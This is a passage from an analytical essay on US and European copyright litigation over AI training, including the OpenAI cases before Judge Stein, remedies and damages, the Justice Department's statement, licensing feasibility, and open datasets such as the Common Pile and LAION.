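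The drafters at LegalEase and its subcontractor Morae Global also did skilled writing for a living, and they lost a source of work when Ross closed. If Ross had built its examples from the opinions alone, it would have needed more hours of work from the drafters.

Thomson Reuters may not collect much either. The ruling settled liability for the 2,243 headnotes but awarded no damages, and in 2025 Sag described Ross as bankrupt. Ross's exit from the market in 2021 was worth more to Thomson Reuters because it removed a competitor.

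## The suits against OpenAI: could copyright slow AI development?

Ross Intelligence closed about a year after Thomson Reuters sued it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released several new models while fighting copyright suits since 2023. The Authors Guild sued it in September 2023. The New York Times followed in December and also named Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen such cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

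The plaintiffs include newspapers, news websites, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, who want to represent a class of book copyright owners. Judge Stein had not yet certified that class as of November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026).

### Payment or delay

The idea of using copyright to slow OpenAI is older than these suits. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, an online forum discussion from the GPT-3 era, started from the worry that faster progress in AI leaves less time for research on making it safe. Developers were training language models on data they had not licensed, so requiring licenses would leave them with much less data. The opening post suggested funding artists' lawsuits, as the investor Peter Thiel had funded the privacy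 suit that bankrupted the gossip publisher Gawker.

Other participants objected that the rule would favour giant companies, which can afford to license or create data, and countries where the law is weakly enforced. They also said it might push developers from language models towards systems that learn by trial and error, which need less human writing and which some participants thought more dangerous. One called an indirect ban "evil" and said that anyone who wants a ban should argue for it openly.

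Copyright still appeals to people who want to slow AI development, because the law already exists and aggrieved creators will bring the cases themselves. But most of those creators want money. The Authors Guild's lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2023), said the Guild was seeking statutory damages and an injunction "in the form of a fair licensing regime". The Times and other news publishers want damages for each article, and the Times has licensed its journalism to Amazon.

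Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, counted over 30 US suits whose plaintiffs were, between them, seeking bans on training without consent, billions of dollars and the destruction of existing models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks these suits are probably "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". If so, the threat to shut down a model helps plaintiffs mainly by raising the price of a settlement. An outsider who paid for such a suit in the hope of delaying AI could not usually stop the plaintiff from accepting a good offer. Gawker is a poor precedent for this strategy, since it was a small company facing a $140 million verdict.

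### The case in December 2026

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers say 10.8 million articles were taken, while OpenAI says it found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs. The authors filed a motion the same day asking Stein to rule that the companies infringed copyright by pirating their books and copying them for training (Authors Guild, 2026). Microsoft (2026) argues that the authors have struggled to provide evidence for the harms they fear.

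In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a conflict of interest over funding, as Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike out the study. Both sides finished their written arguments in November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.

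He also has 56 briefs from outsiders. Kang counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. They most often discuss whether a market for training licences exists. The Association of American Publishers and its partners call licensing "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The Copyright Alliance lists deals as evidence, including the Times's with Amazon and OpenAI's with the German publisher Axel Springer. Sag, who supports neither side, replies in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible.

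This argument is a problem for people who want copyright to slow AI. A duty to license could stop much of the training if licensing is impossible, but judges would then have more reason to call the training fair use. If licensing is easy, OpenAI has less excuse for not paying, but having to pay would hardly slow it down. The plaintiffs' best case in court is therefore that their victory would do AI development little harm.

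The briefs also disagree on whether training is transformative. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, says developers analyse works and do not copy them for anyone to read. The Copyright Alliance says the Supreme Court's Warhol decision undermines that defence, and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. At least 44 briefs discuss market dilution. Hollywood's unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists worry about losing their Amazon readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation answers that the author of *Bridgerton* has no right to keep rival romances off the market.

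In its brief, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI left this brief out when it published extracts from 20 filings that back fair use for training. It included Sag's brief, although Sag formally supports neither party.

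### Would a judge order OpenAI to stop?

Even if Stein finds infringement, the plaintiffs must pass a separate test to get an injunction. The Supreme Court set it in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, and the federal appeals court in New York has since applied it to copyright. A plaintiff must show four things:

1. The infringement has caused harm that nobody can undo.
2. Money would not make up for that harm.
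3. The hardship an order would spare the plaintiff outweighs the hardship it would cause the defendant.
4. An order would not damage the public interest.

The plaintiffs have a fair case that their harm is irreparable, because nobody can easily count the readers that a chatbot has drawn away. They would struggle to show that money is inadequate, because the Times sells licences to AI companies and the authors suing OpenAI have asked for a licensing regime. Taking ChatGPT away from its users would also weigh heavily against an injunction when a court considers the balance of hardships and the public interest.

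The Times was itself a defendant in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), in which the Supreme Court ruled that it and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles into databases. The publishers had warned that a ruling against them would leave gaps in the historical record. The Court replied that an injunction need not follow, since the two sides could agree on payment and judges could draw on existing licensing models. Judge Stein could likewise find that OpenAI infringed copyright without issuing an injunction, and leave the parties to agree on payment.

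How much an injunction slowed OpenAI would depend on what it covered. Stein might forbid only future copying of the plaintiffs' works, and OpenAI could comply by leaving them out. At 1,000 words each, 10.8 million articles come to about 11 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, so the articles would make up about 0.1% of a dataset that size. News articles are probably more useful for training than the average web page, but other sites repeat many of the facts in them. Such an order would still help publishers, who have no other reliable way to refuse such copying. Kang notes that Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis over robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid, because its instructions are "merely requests".

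An order to stop offering existing models would do far more damage. OpenAI would have to replace them before it could sell anything, unless it had newer models the order did not cover.

### Is a trained model an infringing copy?

After a final judgment, US judges can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive of pirated novels clearly qualifies. A model's weights are harder to classify because they encode a few works closely but most hardly at all.

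The Munich court treated Suno's model as a copy of the songs it had memorised, and the U.S. Copyright Office thinks weights can sometimes be copies. OpenAI's figure of 24 reproductions in 20 million chat logs suggests that users seldom see copied articles. But that figure doesn't measure how many articles are in the weights, because few users ask for a whole article and OpenAI's filters may block those who do. The plaintiffs would do better to show what a determined expert can extract from the unfiltered model.

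Even then, Stein could choose something milder than destruction. The statute also allows another "reasonable disposition" of the copies, and he might accept stronger filters or a procedure that removes the memorised passages. Destroying a model because it can reproduce a hundred articles would be hard to justify, since the model can also do a great deal of lawful work.

The authors' suit would also reach only old models. Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI Advance* reports that Stein struck out their allegations about GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and other newer models, and kept claims about models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI could delete every model still covered by the suit without affecting its newest products. The authors could sue again over the newer models, but those would also be old by the time the authors won.

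### Damages and settlement

Statutory damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, so damages for 10.8 million articles would total between $8.1 billion and $324 billion. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a ruling for the Times could "wreak havoc" on the AI industry's business models, and damages of $324 billion would do more harm than that phrase suggests.

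However, US law counts a compilation as one work, so OpenAI can argue that a newspaper should get one award per daily issue, not one per article. A paper with 20 years of daily issues would then have 7,300 works. Its award would be about $5.5 million at the minimum, and $1.1 billion even at the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. How works are counted could matter more to OpenAI than whether a jury thinks it acted wilfully.

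Stein let the authors pursue a separate claim that OpenAI downloaded pirated books, so the company could win the claim over training and still owe damages. In that event OpenAI would probably settle, as Anthropic did, and insist on keeping its models. Damages slow a developer only if they exceed what it can raise from investors, or if investors become too nervous to fund the next model.

### How OpenAI could train without the disputed works

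If Stein ordered OpenAI to withdraw its models and start again without the plaintiffs' works, the nearest precedent would be Suno. Suno launched a retrained music generator less than ten months after its first deal with a major label, and kept selling its old models in the meantime. A general language model needs a far larger and more varied collection of training material, but OpenAI already has the computers, staff and software.

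The delay would depend mainly on how much text OpenAI had to give up. If only the plaintiffs' works were off limits, OpenAI could filter them out and begin training almost at once. If every copyrighted page needed a licence, it would have to find and pay millions of owners. Sag argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs on the radio, but not for billions. OpenAI would then have to rely on deals with large publishers, openly licensed work and books old enough to be out of copyright. In the United States, those are books published before 1931, which don't cover antibiotics or the internet.

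Synthetic data, or text written by a model, could fill some of the gaps. A developer could have an existing model restate the facts from a million articles in new words, then train the next model on the result. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the new text might not infringe, although the plaintiffs could object to the copying that produced it. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require permission from novelists. One participant in the early forum discussion guessed that very capable AI would combine large language models with this kind of trial-and-error learning, and OpenAI has sold such systems since 2024. A court order that made human writing scarce would give developers another reason to rely on trial-and-error learning, as some of the safety-minded objectors feared.

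OpenAI could also train abroad. Sag predicted that defeats in US courts would push AI development overseas rather than stop it. US copyright law generally doesn't reach copying in other countries, so a model trained in Japan might escape a claim about training. But moving would help OpenAI much less if US judges followed the Munich court and treated the model itself as a copy. For people who want copyright to slow AI, whether a model's weights count as a copy therefore matters more than whether training is fair use.

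### A rule based on dependence

Under present law, infringement requires copying. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an output should instead infringe on a work if the AI system could not have generated it without that work in its training collection. Imitating a style could then be infringement, since an imitation of Cormac McCarthy that copies no sentence of *The Road* may still depend on the novel.

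The two economists treat each work as a point in a space whose dimensions are its features. A generator, *g*, turns a collection of works, *C*, into the set *g*(*C*) of everything it can produce. They assume that it can reproduce the works it has, that more works never shrink its range, and that running it on its own output adds nothing. If someone removes a work *c*, the generator can still produce *g*(*C* \ {*c*}). An output is permissible if it survives the removal of any single work, so the permissible set is

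*p*(*C*) = ⋂ *g*(*C* \ {*c*}), taken over every *c* in *C*.

If novels differed only in how dark they were, measured on a numerical scale, and the generator could blend any two, it could use novels at 0 and 1 to produce everything in between. Removing either novel would leave only the other, so no output would be permissible. With eleven novels at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, outputs below 1 would depend on the novel at 0 and outputs above 9 on the novel at 10. Everything from 1 to 9 would be permissible, which is 80% of the range. With 101 novels spaced the same way, the figure would be 98%.

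Liang and Lu's main theorem gives general conditions under which this pattern holds. It assumes that new works arrive independently and at random, from a distribution with light tails, meaning that extreme works are very rare. It also assumes that new works can appear in every direction, that the generator can blend its outputs, and that a slight contraction of the collection shrinks its range only slightly. Under these conditions, the permissible share of the range tends to 100% as the collection grows, because there are eventually so many works that the generator can reach almost any output without needing any particular work.

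The theorem does not cover heavy tails, where a new work is sometimes far more extreme than all earlier ones. Liang and Lu use the Pareto distribution to show that the limit on the generator can then last forever. In their example, the permissible share of the range is at most the position of the second most extreme work divided by that of the most extreme. If works twice as extreme are a quarter as common, that ratio averages two-thirds however large the collection gets, so on average at least a third of the range stays off limits.

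Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may have light tails, while literary fiction and avant-garde art may have heavy ones. If so, their rule would help romance and fantasy writers least, though their books resemble many others and they seem to face the most competition from AI. Meta claims that no individual text matters much to a model, which would mean that its collection has reached the stage the theorem describes.

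Creators would do better by claiming as a group. Liang and Lu also apply the test with several works removed at once, and show that larger protected groups leave fewer permissible outputs. If all copyrighted works counted as one group, a developer could offer only outputs it could have generated from unprotected works.

Stein cannot apply this rule, because copyright law contains no such test. The rule would also be hard to administer. Retraining a model without each disputed work is usually too expensive, so a court would have to rely on estimates. The theorem measures the share of possible outputs, not their value, and a small share could include the outputs that customers want most. Since the rule restricts outputs, a developer could block the outputs that broke it and keep training larger models.

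### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026 the US government took OpenAI's side on training in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). A statement of interest tells a judge what the government thinks about a case to which it is not a party. The government needs no permission to file one, and Sag, who largely agreed with this one, notes that the judge is free to ignore it. The department made these points:

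- **National security.** The armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI to analyse information, improve weapons and choose targets. Rules that make AI much harder to develop in the United States help adversaries who don't have such rules.
- **Competition.** Only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for licences, and the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives.
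- **Purpose.** Developers copy articles to teach a model statistical patterns in language, whereas newspapers publish them to inform or entertain readers. That makes training highly transformative.
- **Separate uses.** A court should judge training apart from output. If ChatGPT reproduces an article, that may infringe, but it doesn't make the training unlawful.
- **Market harm.** Only output that substantially resembles a work can harm its market in the sense that matters for fair use. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and the department says that under the dilution theory she would have owed him money for her own books.
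- **Public benefit.** Even if competition from AI did count as harm, the benefits of language models to writers and everyone else would outweigh it.
- **Remedies.** A "tiny sliver" of copied outputs would not justify an order that cut off output in general or training.
- **Congress.** Any wholesale rewriting of copyright for AI is a job for elected representatives. The president has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, but without deciding when developers need a licence.

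Chhabria's reply to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren also applies to the Didion example. Separating training from output is more useful, but it also favours OpenAI, because it overlooks that developers train commercial models to sell their output. Judges in the Ross case considered the purpose of the finished product when they assessed the training.

### Does the national interest require free training?

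The national-interest argument depends on licensing being a serious burden, but the department is oddly cautious on this point. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether a licensing regime would be feasible, and says only that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage, whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled for this reason, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). The position is not contradictory, since licensing could burden companies without ruining them, but a modest burden is weak support for a claim about national security. Sag's argument that nobody could license billions of works would have supported the claim better, and he complained that the department had not explained this well.

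Rightsholders point to the deals developers have already signed. These show that AI companies can pay for some text and stay in business, but not that they could pay for all of it. The $8.1 billion minimum for the news publishers' articles is about 1% of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing. If a licensing system could cover everyone else's work for a similar sum, China would gain very little. If it could not, American developers would be at a real disadvantage, because the time spent tracing owners would set them back more than the fees.

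The government could also meet military needs without making all training on copyrighted work free. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, if a company infringes copyright while working for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the government, and only for money. The government could authorise the copying for a defence model and pay the newspapers. The Department of Justice mentions this law only to say that the government did not authorise OpenAI's copying. Paying for defence models would address the security argument better than the economic one, because it would not help the commercial products whose revenue funds most AI research.

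National security is also hard to fit into the fair use test. Judges may count public benefits under the fourth factor, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression, and a benefit such as better missile targeting does not. The argument would be stronger at the injunction stage, where the public interest is part of the test. Even a judge who rejected fair use might cite national security as a reason to award money and leave the models running.

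Fischer and Flynn report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, the two agencies that know most about the subject. Their sources were anonymous, and both offices declined to comment. The surprise gives Stein less reason to treat the filing's argument as the considered view of the whole government, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The Copyright Office had endorsed market dilution in its report. The department dismisses that reasoning as "threadbare" and notes that the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, is challenging her removal.

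Parts of the statement read more like complaints about the press than legal argument. It describes licence fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", and it praises an independent writer who used a language model to dispute the Times's reporting on data centres and water. Fischer and Flynn count the filing among several in which the Trump administration has backed AI firms, media allies or opponents of particular news outlets.

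Those who want to slow AI can accept the department's premise that liability would hold developers back. They would still need an answer to its point about rivals abroad, because a delay that affects only American companies gives safety researchers less extra time. The government could also undo a court victory for copyright owners. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published a proposal to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make copyright owners license their works for training on terms set by a single tribunal. Authors would be paid but could no longer refuse, so the plan would be much less useful to people who want delay than to those who want payment.

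### Have the lawsuits slowed AI so far?

There is no measurable sign that copyright suits have slowed the leading developers. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when the Authors Guild sued. By the time Stein ruled on which models the authors' suit could cover, the authors were trying to add GPT-5. The Justice Department's statement cites an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. No US court has ordered OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to withdraw a general-purpose model because of copyright.

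The suits have put some burden on AI companies. Anthropic paid a settlement and bought the print books it scanned, and OpenAI has had to search 20 million chat logs and pay for more than three years of litigation. Legal caution may also have kept some useful text out of training. The same kind of expense can stop a small company completely, as it did Ross.

Nobody has estimated how much faster the large developers would have moved without the lawsuits. A fair test would compare companies with similar computing power but different legal risks, and such companies are hard to find. Investment also rose enormously over the same years, which could hide a modest delay. If the suits had delayed OpenAI by a month or two since 2023, the delay would not show in its release dates. A delay of a year would be much easier to notice, and the record contains no evidence of one.

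A larger effect is still possible, but only if Stein rejects fair use and then issues a broad injunction or finds that the weights are copies, the order survives an appeal, and OpenAI does not settle. Appeals can take years, and the newest model in the authors' suit, GPT-4o mini, came out in July 2024.

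## Open datasets and open communities: who could still build AI under stricter copyright

OpenAI has paid lawyers for more than three years and could probably pay for many licences too, but a university laboratory or a group of volunteers could not afford either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) therefore expects a licensing requirement to leave AI to the companies that already lead it, and the Justice Department made a similar argument to Judge Stein. Critics of stricter copyright also expect it to hurt people who share their work freely or build on other people's work, such as open-source programmers, researchers and fan artists. Some open-source programmers, however, have themselves sued AI companies.

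### One licence bill, two budgets

Suppose that licences for a full set of training data cost $400 million a year for any buyer. A company with an annual budget of $20 billion would spend 2% of it on them, while a start-up with a budget of $100 million would need four times that amount. The company could spread the cost over 400 million users at $1 each, but a start-up with a million users would have to recover $400 from each.

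Rightsholders could avoid this by charging each developer a percentage of its budget. At 2%, the large company would still pay $400 million, but the start-up would pay only $2 million. Suno's revenue-sharing deals work similarly. The cost of making deals is harder to scale down. If the start-up needed 1,000 contracts and each took $5,000 of legal work, it would spend $5 million on legal work in addition to the $2 million for licences.

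Mantegna (2024), in *ARTificial*, points to another advantage of large AI companies. They promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, which a small company can't credibly do, so a business worried about lawsuits has a reason to buy from them.

The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect that big developers may even gain from buying licences they don't need. OpenAI and Amazon have paid publishers that had not sued them, even though AI companies tell judges that training requires no licence. Each deal adds to the evidence of a licensing market that later developers will face in court. Lemley and Noti-Victor call it "anticompetitive acquiescence" when a company accepts a cost because it will hurt rivals more. They cite music streaming as a precedent, where established services paid a disputed royalty for almost a decade before Congress made it compulsory. They admit that motives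 are hard to establish. They also want judges to give the deals little weight, which would help Anthropic and Stability AI, both of which Lemley represents in court.

Many of the deals can be explained more simply as payments for access. Sag (2025) notes in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and could not sue over them, yet Google and OpenAI pay it for reliable access. News publishers sell access to paywalled articles and permission to summarise them. A start-up would have to pay for such access even if every court ruled that training was fair use.

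In *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, Jing (2026) replies that a licensing precedent hurts a small company only if somebody sues it. A lawsuit costs about the same whether the defendant is worth $100 billion or has four employees, and a publisher that beats the four-person company gets a bankrupt debtor and bad press. Jing, who investigated the AI industry at the Federal Trade Commission, points out that nearly all the main defendants so far have had plenty of money. Companies that buy patents in order to sue also tend to sue companies with money. In one analysis she cites, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's cash roughly doubled its odds of being sued.

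Ross is a counterexample to Jing's reasoning, because Thomson Reuters had little money to win by suing it but could remove a competitor. The reasoning also offers little reassurance to a university, which has assets to lose and can't plan its research on the hope that nobody will sue. Jing accepts that collective licensing bodies could make small developers worth pursuing, since they could send standard demands to thousands of them at little cost. She thinks exclusive deals are the more lasting danger, because they keep a rival away from the text whatever the courts decide about fair use.

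### Can anyone license billions of works?

A single book or post adds so little to a large model that negotiating a license for it costs more than it is worth. Licensing is therefore practical only with owners of big collections, such as the magazine company Condé Nast. Sag argues that there are too few of these owners, and that they own too little, to supply the text needed to train a large model. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and the result would still lack the variety of the web.

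Collecting societies solve a similar problem in music. ASCAP, which collects money for American songwriters, knows which songs people play and pays accordingly. It makes no bank transfers under $1 and sends no cheques under $100. Nobody can reliably trace which texts shaped a chatbot's answer, so Sag thinks a society for language models would have to divide its money equally. If it shared $1 billion among two billion people who had posted something online, each would be owed 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's minimum for a bank transfer.

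Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, defends licensing from the publishers' side. This is compatible with Sag's position, because Stratton is discussing books, journals and other professional publications, while Sag is discussing everything on the web. A licensing requirement limited to professional works might be workable, but copyright protects forum posts as fully as novels.

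If Sag is right, even a very rich company could not comply fully by paying rights holders. Companies that own large websites would then have the advantage, because their users often agree to terms that let the site use or license what they post. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers share code. A start-up has nothing comparable, and charging it a lower percentage would not help.

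Some economists and lawyers would keep licensing but require equal terms. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that unless access is non-discriminatory, both the AI and publishing markets will become more concentrated. García suggests compulsory licences to make it easier for new companies to enter.

Rightsholders also object to the idea that creators should accept less so that AI companies can compete. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) argued that limits on copyright help prevent monopolies. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, replied that nobody asks engineers, chip makers or power companies to work for nothing to help competition. It added that unlicensed data is expensive too, since few newcomers could afford a book-scanning project like Anthropic's.

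Unlike a chip, which serves one developer at a time, a novel can be used by many developers for training at no extra cost to the novelist. Extra readers don't cost the novelist anything either, but the law still lets novelists charge for each copy. Copyhype's fairness argument holds even if EFF is right about competition. But Copyhype doesn't show that the concentration of AI comes from other causes, such as the price of chips.

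### The Common Pile

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. Researchers from universities, non-profits and small companies assembled it to test what a developer can build without unlicensed text. Its 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books from before 1929, open-source code and Wikipedia. The team also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos that their makers had released under an open licence.

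The Common Pile v0.1 leaves out anything whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation. It also avoids text written by language models, because it is unsettled whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce text that is free to use. The biggest difficulty was licence laundering, where someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. A notice on a web page may also cover a photograph but not the article beside it. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of the web for open licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

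To test the collection, they trained models on a filtered version and compared them with other models. The two main models, called Comma, have 7 billion weights each.

| Comparison | Training text per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small identical models, each trained on a different dataset | 28 billion tokens | The Common Pile beat three other open datasets on every test; FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web pages, did best on most |
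| First Comma model against models of similar size, including the first Llama | 1 trillion tokens | Comma led on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin in programming |
| Second Comma model against Llama 2 and two others | 2 trillion tokens | Roughly level |
| Both Comma models against Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba | 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 | Qwen3 led on most tests |

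At equal budgets, training only on open text reduced the models' performance fairly little. They did well on academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport. The gap with Qwen3 has at least two causes. Alibaba paid to train on 18 times as much text as the second Comma model, which supports the view that money matters more than licences. But Kandpal and colleagues were also short of text. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and they suspected that even this much repetition had held the model back. At the same rate, a 36-trillion-token run would repeat some sources nearly 300 times.

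A small developer can build a useful small model without asking anyone's permission, but there isn't yet enough open text to train a model as large as those of leading companies. Under a strict licensing requirement, small developers would probably survive but fall further behind these companies.

Later projects have done more to expand the supply of text than to improve models' capabilities. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the Common Pile. It beat other open models of its size but not the 7-billion-weight Comma models. For *The German Commons* (2025), Schweter and Genêt helped gather 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of the amount Meta used for Llama 3. None of these projects has produced a model close to the leading ones. Comma only matched Llama 2, which was almost two years old by then, and the largest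 companies have greatly improved their models since.

These projects also differ on what an open licence allows. Wikipedia uses a "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. Kandpal and colleagues included such text. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch dataset, excludes it because a model might count as an adaptation, which its owner would then have to release on those terms. KL3M, another open dataset, also excludes it and consists almost entirely of government documents. If courts decide that models are copies or adaptations of their training text, developers who rely on open text could lose much of it.

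Training on open text doesn't fully resolve creators' complaints either. Kandpal and colleagues concede that people who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind, and nobody pays them for that use. Novelists might face weaker competition from a model trained on few novels published after 1928, but the researchers did not test fiction.

The team also had a practical reason for caution. An earlier open dataset, the Pile, included Books3, and copyright complaints led to its removal from the web. Developers who keep their data secret are harder to catch, so the threat of a copyright claim is greatest for those who publish their data. Yet outside researchers need published datasets to study memorisation or audit a model's sources.

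### LAION and the photographer

LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion entries, each pairing the web address of an image with a description of it. The dataset contains no pictures, but to build it, LAION downloaded the images in 2021 and used software to check whether each matched its description. One image was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by bots. Kneschke sued for an order to stop LAION copying his work.

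He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) sets out the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning. LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but two exceptions in German law excused it:

- **Text and data mining by anyone.** Checking a picture against its description is automated analysis of a work that was lawfully accessible. An owner can opt out, but only in machine-readable form, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could read the agency's ordinary sentence as a refusal.
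- **Text and data mining for research.** LAION pursues non-commercial purposes, and building the dataset counts as applied research even though companies can use the result. This exception has no opt-out.

The court did not have to decide whether training a generative model is also text and data mining. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, addressed that question on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thought the European exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access and doesn't collect from obvious pirate sites. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they often follow such opinions.

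Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September (Deutschlandfunk's *Urheberrecht* (2026)), and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the judgment date. If he wins, people who assemble datasets in the open will be most affected. Paying $1 per image would have cost LAION $5.85 billion, but Getty Images could train an image generator on its own library.

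Kneschke still has a fair complaint. Stability AI, a commercial company, used LAION's dataset to train Stable Diffusion, so an exception for non-profit research helped a business that competes with photographers. The machine-readable rule was also hard for a photographer to meet in 2021. Today's language models can interpret a sentence that bans bots, so the same words might count as an opt-out now, but that doesn't help someone whose pictures LAION already processed.

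### Programmers against GitHub Copilot

Open-source programmers let anyone reuse their code, but most of their licences set conditions, such as keeping the author's name and the licence text attached. Programmers can enforce these conditions because they own the copyright in their code. GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot, a tool that suggests code, on software published on GitHub. A group of programmers responded with a proposed class action against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI.

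Their case depends mainly on a rule in a 1998 US law against removing copyright information. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains that this information, including any licence, must stay with the work when somebody copies it. The programmers say GitHub stripped it out for training, and that Copilot now reproduces their code without it. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023 (Knowing Machines, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*). In June 2024 he also dismissed the claims about missing information, because Copilot's suggestions were not identical to the originals. By that reasoning, Copilot could repeat a programmer's function with one variable renamed and no credit, without breaking the rule. He let the programmers continue suing the companies for breach of contract over the open-source licences (National Law Review, *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*).

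The programmers appealed over whether the copy has to be identical. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations filed a brief supporting them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*). Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical*, described the panel as doubtful at the February 2026 hearing. The court had not ruled by 30 July, when the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) listed the case as on appeal.

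The suit complicates the claim that stronger copyright hurts open communities, because members of one such community are asking for stronger protection. They shared their code on the condition that they be credited, which Copilot doesn't do. But a win could also hurt people who build open models. The Common Pile contains code under licences that require a notice. Kandpal and colleagues say that keeping credits in a dataset is fairly easy, but that tracing a model's output to its sources is an unsolved research problem. The 1998 law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which a volunteer project could not survive for long.

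### Researchers, libraries and fan artists

Academics have for years relied on fair use to analyse huge collections of text with software. EFF warns in *AI And Copyright*, an essay reprinted by Techdirt, that requiring licences would make such research too expensive or impossible. It says studies have found more of this research in countries whose law protects it, though that may be partly because countries with strong universities are more likely to pass such laws. EFF also mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and software that sorts telescope data. These are weak examples, since AlphaFold learned from a public database of protein structures and astronomers mostly analyse their own measurements. A licensing requirement would be a much bigger problem for historians who search a century of newspapers.

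Libraries also depend on fair use. In 2014 an appeals court in New York let HathiTrust, a digital library shared by universities, copy whole books to make them searchable and accessible to blind readers. Mantegna worries that judges who narrow fair use to restrain rich AI companies will create precedents against defendants like HathiTrust. But judges can draw distinctions. HathiTrust's search tool didn't produce new books, and the Third Circuit ruled for UpCodes and against Ross within five months. Lawmakers can also protect research explicitly, as Germany did with the exception that covered LAION.

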